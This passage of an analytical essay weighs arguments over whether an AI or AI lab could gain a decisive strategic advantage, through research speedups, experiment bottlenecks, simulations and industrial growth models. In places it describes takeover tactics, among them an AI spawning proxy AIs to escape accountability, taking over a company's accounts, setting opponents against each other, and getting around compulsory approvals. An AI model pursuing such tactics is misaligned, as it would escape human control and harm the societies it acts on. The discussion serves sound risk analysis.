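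He also suggested that an AI could eventually own most of what anyone produced by stealing faster than the world economy grew. At 3% growth, that means stealing about $3.6 trillion a year, which is more than all the world's armies spend and would be difficult to hide. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought an economically dominant company was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start stealing the world's resources and get away with it.

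The challenger had a better reply to this. An AI could create other AIs that counted as separate entities, so that nobody could hold it responsible for what they did. It could take over a company's name, signature and bank account, and so in practice become the company. And it could set its opponents against each other, as the Italian mafia did when it ran legitimate businesses, controlled part of the police and disrupted the rest. This last tactic is a problem for Christiano's arithmetic, which depends on the rest of the world acting together against a small project. Most of the time it doesn't act together, just as Mexico did not unite against Cortés.

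Christiano himself thought the most realistic way for a small project to outweigh the rest of the world was an abrupt change in which resources matter. If AI research went from a small part of the world economy to nearly all that counted, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

For that to happen, the company's assets would have to become about 90,000 times as valuable relative to everything else, and the company would have to own at least 90% of whatever had become valuable. If five companies each held a fifth of the world's AI research capacity, the same change would leave each of them with 20% at most. The change would also have to come as a surprise, because investors and governments who saw it coming would buy or seize a share beforehand. Christiano thought such a surprise wasn't too likely, and that clearer communication could reduce the chance of one.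 But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably lead to a decisive strategic advantage. That concession matters more now, because he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

### What a six-month lead is worth

In a 2019 essay on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo tried to show that one project could win even without a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's own picture, in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast.

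Kokotajlo argued that during the industrial era, a thirty-year lead in technology was enough to conquer the world. He thought Germany in 1939, for example, could have beaten every country of 1910 combined. (One reader objected that its tanks would have run out of fuel, since the industries of 1910 couldn't have supplied them, and Kokotajlo admitted this might be right.) If progress goes ten times as fast, a three-year lead should give the same advantage. If it goes a hundred times as fast, a lead of less than four months should be enough, and technology projects often have leads of that length today.

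If progress becomes ten times faster and a project stays six months ahead of its rival, the rival lacks what would ordinarily be five years of progress.

Kokotajlo also expected spying to help the rival less when progress speeds up, because it depends partly on people slowly working their way into organizations. Suppose a spy delivers everything the leader knows, but three months late. At the normal pace, this leaves the rival three months behind. At ten times the pace, the leader makes two and a half years of normal progress before the stolen work arrives. The rival also has to put the work to use. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

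Five years of progress isn't decisive by Kokotajlo's own standard. A six-month lead would be worth thirty years of progress only if progress ran at about 60 times the normal pace. Kokotajlo himself found a worse problem with the argument, which he explained in early 2021 in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. If each project speeds up through its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from public research, which he compares to a wind that blows on both cars equally, the distance hardly changes and the second car covers it faster and faster. At ten times the normal pace, a rival would need only 18 days to match a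 stock of secrets that would normally take six months.

In a simple model, how quickly a leader can regain its lead after research speeds up depends heavily on its share of the research. Suppose public research produces 90 useful ideas a year, the leader finds another 10 that it keeps secret, and its rival has only the public ones. With a hoard of 45 secret ideas, the leader is six months ahead. If all research then speeds up tenfold, the rival gets 900 ideas a year, so the same hoard is a lead of only 18 days, and the leader needs 450 secret ideas to be six months ahead again. At 100 new secrets a year, that takes about four years, even if nothing leaks. If the leader instead does 30% of all the research, it takes about one year.

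Kokotajlo thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The model doesn't prove this, since it assumes that all ideas are equal and that the rival makes no discoveries of its own, but it does show why concentration matters more than the length of the initial lead. The disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is also relevant here, because one company can do 30% of the important research only if progress doesn't depend on thousands of small contributions from elsewhere.

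It is also doubtful that a small project could stay secret. Hanson said during the debate that if an AI took two years to become dominant and people noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping something secure for two years is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of". More recently, Kokotajlo said in a podcast interview with Rodriguez that security experts at major AI labs believe China has probably already penetrated the labs. A spy who can copy a trained model gets a working system, whereas the Soviet spies got only descriptions of how to build one. Spying may well continue at human speed while each theft becomes far more valuable. Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive advantage is more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, because he expects leaks to speed up less than technology does. But he isn't sure this outweighs the automatic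 shrinking of leads.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less than either had thought. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would happen sooner if progress sped up, but he doubts that a company could do it. Kokotajlo answers that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the United States government through lobbying, activism and some skullduggery rather than fighting it, probably after the company's own AIs have taken over the company. Whoever controlled the United States would start with about a quarter of world output, and would need to grow threefold to match everyone else, rather than 2,400-fold.

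## The case that experiments, not thinking, set the pace

Kokotajlo assumes in his calculations that technology could advance ten or a hundred times as fast as normal. AI might achieve that if research were all thinking, but somebody also has to make each new drug or material and test whether it works. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, argues that a superintelligence would have to wait for the making and testing just as we do.

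Drug research shows how long experiments can take. Perhaps 10^33 molecules are worth considering as drugs. Making one takes days or weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. A superintelligence might choose a much better molecule than a human chemist would, but the clinical trials would still take years.

In engineering, Amdahl's law is the rule that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies this rule to research. If reading the literature and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. For the whole project to go 16 times as fast, the work that AI can't speed up must take no more than a sixteenth of the original time.

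Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of experiments, though, and a cleverer scientist might not need all of them. Much depends on how many experiments intelligence can save, which Luuk tries to calculate.

### Luuk's chain of conditions

Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) separately from 0 to 1, and adds up three ways of affecting the world:

competence = IKC + KC + C

The first term is discovery, which takes intelligence, knowledge and control. The second is following a known recipe, which takes knowledge and control but little intelligence. The third is control alone, as when a dictator of ordinary ability inherits a police state. Suppose an AI has a perfect score of 1 for intelligence but only 0.1 each for knowledge and control. Its competence is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.12. Halving its intelligence lowers this only to 0.115, while doubling its control raises it to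 0.24.

Luuk presents the formula as a bookkeeping device and doesn't claim to have measured anything. Control comes out on top because he gave it a term of its own. The formula also describes a single moment, and Bostrom would answer that a mind with perfect intelligence wouldn't stay at 0.1 on the other two for long. They disagree about how fast those scores could rise. Luuk breaks that question into six conditions:

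- **T1.** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2.** It already has the knowledge it needs (T2a), or it doesn't (T2b).
- **T3.** If it doesn't, it gets the knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- **T4.** It turns the knowledge into control quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- **T5.** Enough knowledge and enough control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
- **T6.** It uses this ability quickly, later or never.

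"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" means months to years. A fast catastrophe follows if T1 and T5 hold and the agent has the knowledge or gets it quickly, gains control quickly, and acts at once.

Luuk's argument about experiments targets T3. It is a good objection to Yudkowsky's molecular factory, which requires new knowledge about the physical world, but a much weaker one to an AI that finds a faction to fight for it, as Cortés did, since such an AI might already know enough. Luuk accepts this and says the argument then moves to T4 and the question of who would let the AI take control.

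The chain also starts with a superintelligence that already exists, so slow experiments don't by themselves imply a slow takeoff. An AI might become superintelligent in weeks by improving its software, although AI research also involves experiments, which need chips. It might then spend years turning its intelligence into power.

Luuk argues that intelligence can't replace missing knowledge. He says that Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein, failed to come up with the normal distribution, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or the theory of relativity because he lacked two thousand years of accumulated results. That is surely right, but two of the three examples are mathematics, which doesn't require a laboratory. For those, Archimedes needed more time to think or more colleagues, and an AI that ran thousands of fast copies of itself would have plenty of both. Only relativity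 supports Luuk's argument, because measurements of the speed of light that no ancient Greek could have made helped lead physicists to it.

### The simulation

Luuk then built a simulation with 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent can test only after confirming others. Most versions also include nine useless hypotheses for every real one. The agent tests one hypothesis at a time, and its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available test rather than picking at random. A test takes one unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones, regardless of the agent's intelligence.

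The advantage of a more intelligent agent follows from simple algebra. Let h and l be the chances that the higher and lower agent pick the best test outright, and let r be the share of available tests that are useful. An agent that picks at random still succeeds with probability r, so the higher agent finds useful tests faster by a factor of

M = [h + (1 − h)r] / [l + (1 − l)r]

When h = 0.9, l = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the numerator is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and the denominator is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, so the more intelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. If every test is useful, M is 1 and intelligence makes no difference. If useful tests are extremely rare, M approaches its upper limit of h/l, which is 9 here, however hard the problem is.

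The simulation stayed under this ceiling. The table gives the average time each agent took to make all the discoveries it could:

| Setting | Ordinary agent (0.1) | Superintelligent agent (0.9) | Perfect chooser (1.0) | Superintelligent agent's speedup over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three useless hypotheses per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
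| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The perfect chooser needed 902 units of time in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. It needed about nine tests in each, so the difference mostly reflects the assumption that a physical test takes 100 units, rather than a discovery about the physical world.

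If each physical test takes a week, the ordinary agent needs about 20 months, the superintelligent agent ten weeks and the perfect chooser nine weeks. The perfect chooser would need nine hours if each test took an hour, and nine years if each took a year.

Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff. Superintelligence hardly helps with easy problems, because an ordinary agent solves them quickly too. It helps a lot with hard problems, but mainly because the ordinary agent wastes so much time on them. Adding useless hypotheses took the ordinary agent from 22 units to 98, while the superintelligent agent went only from 12 to 13. In physical research, hard problems also tend to have slow tests, so solving them can take a long time even with a large speedup.

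He makes an exception for purely digital domains, such as finding flaws in software, breaking into networks or manipulating financial systems, because an AI can fail a huge number of times there in a short time. To slow it down, he proposes compulsory delays. In two of the simulated settings, he required slow approval for ten of the most important steps. In the digital setting, this made the superintelligent agent almost five times slower but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower, because the ordinary agent was already spending most of its time on useless tests. However, agents in the simulation can't forge or get around an approval, which is what people worry a superintelligence would do.

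### Where the ceiling comes from

The ninefold ceiling is 0.9 divided by 0.1. Luuk didn't measure how often real scientists pick the best available experiment, and one time in ten seems generous for a field where nobody knows what will work. He also ran an agent that picked the best experiment about one time in a hundred. The ceiling on the speedup over that agent is 100, and in the physical setting the superintelligent agent was 55 times faster. If each test takes a week, the superintelligence needs ten weeks for work that takes the weaker agent more than ten years.

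That changes the strategic conclusion. If technology advanced 9 times as fast for both the leader and the follower, a six-month lead would be worth four and a half years of normal progress. At 55 times, it would be worth about 27 years, close to the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought would be enough to conquer the world. Luuk's formula is correct, but we can't tell from it alone which of these cases we are in.

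The simulation also assumes that intelligence affects only the choice of test, but in practice a good scientist designs better tests. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. A chemist can instead number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit. The third mixture, for example, contains every compound whose third digit is 1, so it kills the bacterium only if the right compound's third digit is 1. Together, the ten results give the right compound's full number, provided the compounds don't interfere with each other, and the chemist needs no hunch about which compound is best. All ten tests can run on the same day.

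Luuk replies to this kind of objection that a new method is itself a hypothesis, which researchers have to test at the normal speed. But they have to test the method only once, and every later test benefits. The first human genome took 13 years to sequence, and a genome now takes about a day. Luuk admits that fixed test times are the model's strongest assumption and that better instruments could make later tests much faster.

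His reply about parallel experiments is stronger. More laboratories can run more tests, but they can't make a single test finish sooner, and some tests depend on the results of others. An AI with enough laboratories could sometimes avoid waiting for those results. Suppose a project takes nine yes-or-no tests in a row, and each result calls for a different follow-up. There are 511 possible tests, so an AI with 511 laboratories could run them all at once and ignore the irrelevant ones. This fails if a later test needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a new material. An AI in hiding would also struggle to arrange 511 laboratories.

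Luuk notes that the simulation also leaves out competition between AIs, the building of new ideas out of old ones, and discovery by reasoning alone. He calls it an illustration, and it illustrates the minimum wait well. If a technology takes nine rounds of tests, each of which depends on the one before, developing it takes at least nine times as long as one test. The simulation doesn't show how many rounds any real technology would take.

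### Whether calculation can replace experiment

An AI that could calculate the result of an experiment wouldn't have to run the experiment. In 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the complete weapon, because its designers trusted their calculations. They didn't trust their calculations for the more complicated plutonium bomb, so they exploded one in the desert first. Both designs relied on years of laboratory measurements. So thinking can replace some tests, including very important ones, once earlier tests have established the facts it depends on.

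Similarly, AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape in minutes, where a laboratory might take months, but it learned to do so from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already worked out.

Even when the laws are known, the calculation can be too big. Writing down the exact quantum state of 300 particles that can each be in two states takes up to 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead, and they need experiments to find where those fail.

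Chaotic systems present another difficulty, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives a simple example in which an object's position, in meters, each second becomes the square of its previous position minus 1.9. An object that starts at 0.5 moves to −1.65, then to about 0.82, and never settles into a pattern. An error of one ten-billionth of a meter in the starting position, about the width of an atom, makes the forecast fail after 49 seconds. With a measurement a million times as precise, the forecast fails after 74 seconds.

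A million-fold gain in precision therefore buys 25 seconds. A million is about 20 doublings, so the error doubles roughly every 1.25 seconds, and the error after t seconds is approximately

error(t) = starting error × 2^(t/1.25)

Each time the starting error is halved, the error takes 1.25 seconds longer to reach any given size, however small it already was. Another million-fold improvement would add another 25 seconds. The same thing happens with three bodies attracting each other by gravity. In one example, improving the precision of measurement from the width of an atom to roughly the smallest length with any meaning in physics extended the forecast from 31 minutes to just under three hours. Some weather researchers think local forecasts can never reach beyond 15 or 16 days.

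*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. This doesn't follow, for reasons that include some given in the paper itself. A trader who can see five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market. In an experiment with the chess program Stockfish, searching a billion positions rather than eight million made it no more likely to find the best move. Although more search had stopped helping Stockfish, another program, AlphaZero, beat it decisively by judging positions better.

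People also get by in chaotic systems without long forecasts. A pilot can't predict gusts a minute ahead but can land by correcting for each one. Chaos is a serious problem for a plan that needs a long series of exact predictions about markets or politics, but it is much less of a problem for an AI that can keep watching and adjusting.

But watching and adjusting requires fast sensors and actuators. billjackson7's *Interface bound agents #3* considers a robot that has to arrange ten objects on an 8 × 8 grid. Specifying the positions takes 20 numbers of three bits each, or 60 bits. If the robot can receive only one bit per second, the job takes at least a minute. If vibration shakes the objects out of place within ten seconds, the robot can't get them all arranged, however intelligent it is.

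The arithmetic is right, but bits are a poor measure of power, since pressing a launch button sends only one. An AI in a data center can also send and receive billions of bits per second, so it is more likely to be limited by how long the world takes to respond.

In *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, Quinn (2026) notes that an AI agent gets detailed error messages within milliseconds when it compiles a program, but waits far longer and learns less when it hires someone to order a protein from a laboratory. Quinn thinks people who expected an almost instant takeover were picturing an AI that gets nanotechnology right on the first attempt, rather than after a lot of trial and error.

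Yudkowsky's one-week plan leaves time for only two deliveries of mail-order proteins, so the AI's thousands of years of thinking would have to make up for having almost no chance to learn from a mistake.

### AI discoveries in 2026

By late 2026 AI was making discoveries of its own, so there is now some evidence about which kinds need a laboratory.

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, which doesn't need physical experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. That failure rate is acceptable when each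 attempt costs little and a computer can check many of the proofs, but a drug company would go bankrupt if it had to run a clinical trial for every attempt.

Theoretical physics can be similar. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation in his former field that he expected to be out of reach because it needed so much computing. Anthropic's AI, Claude, did it within a month. The calculation belongs to a simplified theory that doesn't describe our universe, so there was nothing to measure.

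Reasoning alone doesn't always lead to anything important. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes using Claude to look for places where the same exact calculations turn up in different sciences. It found links to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz reports that these links were often technically correct but unremarkable at first, and that he needed experts in each field to steer the work toward questions that mattered. Experiments didn't cause this delay, though, and a superintelligence would presumably have better judgment about what matters.

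Pure thought might most easily bring power through codebreaking, since breaking the world's encryption would give access to much else. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result was a new quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the American lattice-based standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve. Even a successful attack of this kind would need a large quantum computer, which someone has to build. Luuk argues more generally that a theorem gives no physical control until someone uses it in a machine.

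Biology gives the clearest example of thinking running ahead of testing. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system used to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that a researcher familiar with unpublished work at the University of Copenhagen called the two "essentially the same finding" and thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The search took less than a day because other people had already collected and sequenced the DNA, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work.

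AI can also reduce the number of experiments. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes a test in which Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, an early step in making some drugs. It succeeded with 14 of them, and between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked. At that rate a laboratory has to try three to five designs, on average, to get one that binds, compared with a hundred if one design in a hundred worked. This is the saving that Luuk's formula describes, but it applies only to the first stage. A protein that binds still has to go through safety tests and trials.

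### What scientists report

The best survey evidence so far is from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25% who said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as collecting data and doing physical experiments.

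The scientists also had to check what the AI produced. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time on checking. Some fields need much more checking than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about what a protein does, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

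These findings fit the view that experiments set the pace, but the evidence is limited. The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the answers describe 2026 models used as assistants. A growing backlog might mean that laboratories are too slow, or that AI produces many mediocre ideas and can't identify the ones worth testing. Better judgment would help with the second problem, because a superintelligence with a million hypotheses and room for ten experiments would do fine if it could pick the right ten.

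Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and used an economic model to estimate how much AI could eventually increase research output under different scenarios. In statistics and computer science, output would roughly double with AI's current abilities. It would rise up to 15 or 16 times if AI did every step that isn't physical, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Gains in biology and chemistry would be smaller because of laboratory work, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes. These scenarios are not forecasts, and they cover automating research as people do it now, so they don't allow for an AI that finds a way to avoid most experiments.

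Laboratories are also getting faster. Anthropic is developing a common standard that lets AI agents run microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments in parallel and around the clock. Connecting a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months, but Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) reports that the standard cuts this to hours or minutes. This removes delays between experiments, which can take up most of the total time, but it doesn't make cells divide faster. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

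### Years of progress per year

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggests a way to put all these views on one scale. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks how many years of normal progress fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. Normal progress means the average rate in these fields over the last 20 years or so.

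On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. It then needs only months, weeks or even days to develop technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology, that would have taken people centuries. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI also has to automate physical work, including the manufacture of its own hardware, before progress takes off. The world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Many skeptics expect no takeoff at all. They think AI might speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

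Cotra thinks much of the disagreement about AI risk stems from disagreement about this number, including the dispute over whether the first country to get there would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The table shows what different values would mean. The first pace is an arbitrary example of a modest speedup, the next two come from Luuk's physical setting, and the last is the slowest pace at which "centuries" could pass in a single year.

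| Years of normal progress per calendar year | Time to make one year of normal progress | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 9 | 6 weeks | 4½ years |
| 55 | 1 week | 27 years |
| 200 | under 2 days | 100 years |

At the last of these speeds, the AI would have to learn in less than two days what the world's engineers now learn from a year of building and testing. Faster thinking alone couldn't achieve that. The AI would have to skip nearly all of today's experiments, run them in parallel on an enormous scale, or find much quicker ones. This could happen, but anyone who expects it should be able to explain which of these the AI would do.

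Some technologies are harder to develop than others for any mind, as a nuclear weapon is harder than an axe. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI complains that few people try to work out how difficult future technologies would be. It finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce AIs far better than human experts. But because hardly anyone has worked out how difficult nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft would be, it is less sure that such AIs could build them in a couple of years, as Cotra has argued they likely would.

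Epoch AI proposes making the estimates one technology at a time. A researcher would first define a technology precisely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onward. The researcher would then state assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they control, and estimate how long these AIs would take or what resources they would need. Epoch AI knows of only one person who has done this publicly, Damon Binder, for solar power.

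Epoch AI suggests starting with a case that is easier to imagine than superintelligence, a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. This is its answer to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would come up with. If these AIs could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too, and if they couldn't, we would at least know what the smarter ones would have to do better.

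This kind of reasoning has sometimes worked well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that gunpowder rockets could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI, which gives this example, admits that it chose a success. The example supports both sides of the argument, because Tsiolkovsky got the principle right without launching anything, but engineers then had to build many rockets, and lose them to explosions, before one reached space.

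The important number for Yudkowsky's molecular factory is how many rounds of trial and error it would take. If each round takes four days, three for delivery and one for the test, two rounds take about a week and 50 take more than six months. A rival that is a month behind has probably lost if the factory takes two rounds, but is still in the race if it takes 50. Fifty rounds would also give governments half a year to notice the large orders for unusual proteins.

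## The case that an AI lead becomes dominance through industrial growth

An AI that has to wait for experiments can still build more of what people already know how to make. Some writers therefore expect whoever leads in AI to build factories and power stations faster than anyone else, until the leader's economy is too large for the others to resist. They accept that a superintelligence would need these facilities, and they doubt that it would win within days.

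A shortage of workers normally limits how fast industry can grow. A country can double its stock of machine tools within a few years, but it can't double its workforce that quickly, so many of the new tools would stand idle. If AI and robots did all the work, an economy could manufacture its own workers. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if research were not automated.

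### How one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* starts from the United States' share of world output, about 25%. Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and their shares stay the same as long as they all grow at the same rate.

Now suppose, for illustration, that American output doubles every year while everyone else's doubles every 20 years. The United States starts with a third as much output as the rest of the world, so after t years

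American output ÷ everyone else's = (1/3) × 2^(t − t/20)

This reaches 1, meaning half of world output, after 20 months. The result depends heavily on the leader's doubling time:

| Leader's doubling time | Time to pass half of world output | Time to pass 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 weeks | 8 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | 4.2 years |
| 1 year | 20 months | 8.6 years |
| 2 years | 3.5 years | 18 years |
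| 5 years | 11 years | 55 years |
| 10 years | 32 years | 164 years |

The table assumes that nobody else speeds up, which is unlikely once others can see what robots do for the leader. If the rest of the world also began doubling its output every year, but two years later, the United States would have 55% of world output at that point and would keep that share for as long as both kept doubling. When both sides grow at the same steady rate, a head start gives the leader a fixed multiple of its rivals' output. To reach 99%, the United States would need to keep doubling for almost nine years before anyone followed.

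Forethought's argument therefore relies on growth that keeps accelerating. In its simplified model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, because a larger output pays for more robots, which produce still more output. The formula is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the overall pace. Take two economies of 60 and 40 units that don't trade or share technology. When the larger one has doubled to 120, the smaller one has reached 60. When the larger has grown tenfold to 600, the smaller is at 100, and when the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller has only about 118. The larger economy's share has risen from 60% to 98%. The formula eventually gives an infinite output, so it can hold only until growth runs into physical limits.

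If all the other countries traded with each other, they would form a single economy with 75% of world output and would at first outgrow the United States. The leader has to produce more than half of world output before size works in its favor. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could pass half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70%. Britain's rise took several generations, however. Forming a bloc would be quicker, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

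### When a lead grows by itself

Sytsma asks under what conditions a temporary lead would keep growing without further luck. His model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Better AI is easier to put to use, and wider use brings experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. Imitation and saturated markets can narrow the gaps. If the gaps widen too fast for the follower to restore the balance in time to matter, Sytsma calls the result a decisive economic advantage. He does not claim that the leader could then force others to obey.

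When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations determine whether the lead grows:

change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × usage gap

change in usage gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × usage gap

Here β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. The two λs describe what each gap would do by itself. If both are negative, each gap would shrink if left alone, but the lead still grows if

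βρ > λₓλ_z

In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about 18% a year on its own. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and the lead grows because their product, 0.81, is greater than the product of the λs, 0.04. In another example, the λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead fades because βρ is only 0.005, less than the λs' product of 0.0625. If λₓ is positive, better AI directly speeds up the improvement of AI, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion.

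A hardware shortage slows the leader, but it doesn't necessarily help the follower. If the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centers, the shortage blocks only the follower, which can't afford to overcome it.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs, while in half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities. He let λₓ vary evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. A hundredfold gap developed in more than three quarters of those runs, but in only about one in 18 of the others, where nearly all such gaps came from reinvestment in hardware.

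An economic lead can therefore become decisive without an intelligence explosion, but in this model it rarely grows that large that quickly. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and that its owners can control it.

### How fast factories and power supply could multiply

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has made the best attempt to calculate an automated economy's doubling time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he starts from US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Aluminum smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machinery, and machinery makers buy aluminum. Binder replaces human workers in these tables with robots and computers. He then applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce all of its own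 parts.

With 2017 production methods, he gets a doubling time of 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the machines run. The estimate allows for construction delays and poorer ores. If people consume part of the output rather than reinvesting it, the doubling time rises to between 14 months and about two years.

Robots themselves would hardly limit this growth. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. Factories, machinery and power supply take much longer to pay for themselves. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar doubling time with a cruder method. American manufacturers add about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Forethought shortens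 this to a year or less, mainly because it expects AI to run the same factories much more productively than people do.

A real economy could not start at this pace, because today's factories mostly serve consumers and make few of the machines that make other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder uses energy output to track the shift to making more of them. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes six months to become productive, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

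If American output followed this path while everyone else's doubled every 20 years, the United States would have only 36% of world output after the first doubling. It would pass half after about six and a half years, rather than the 20 months in the earlier example.

AI could raise output before there were many robots by directing human workers through phones and cameras. Forethought guesses that output could rise about tenfold, once, from doubling what each worker produces, tripling firms' productivity through better management, and moving office workers into manual jobs. This would need little new equipment, but any country that could rent the AI could do the same.

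Better production methods could shorten the later doublings. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder estimates doubling times of four to eight months if the economy chooses methods that suit cheap robot labor. Some of the best methods are old. For example, a 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern mill but needed less machinery per ton of steel, which would be a good trade if robots were nearly free.

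Construction time becomes a bigger obstacle as growth speeds up. Suppose machines can produce their own value in new machines every year. Their number doubles every eight months if new machines start working immediately, and every 15 months if each takes a year to install. If the machines were ten times as productive, they would double every 25 days without delays, but would take almost five months with the one-year wait. A superintelligence that designed such machines would therefore speed up growth by much less than tenfold unless it also found ways to install them faster.

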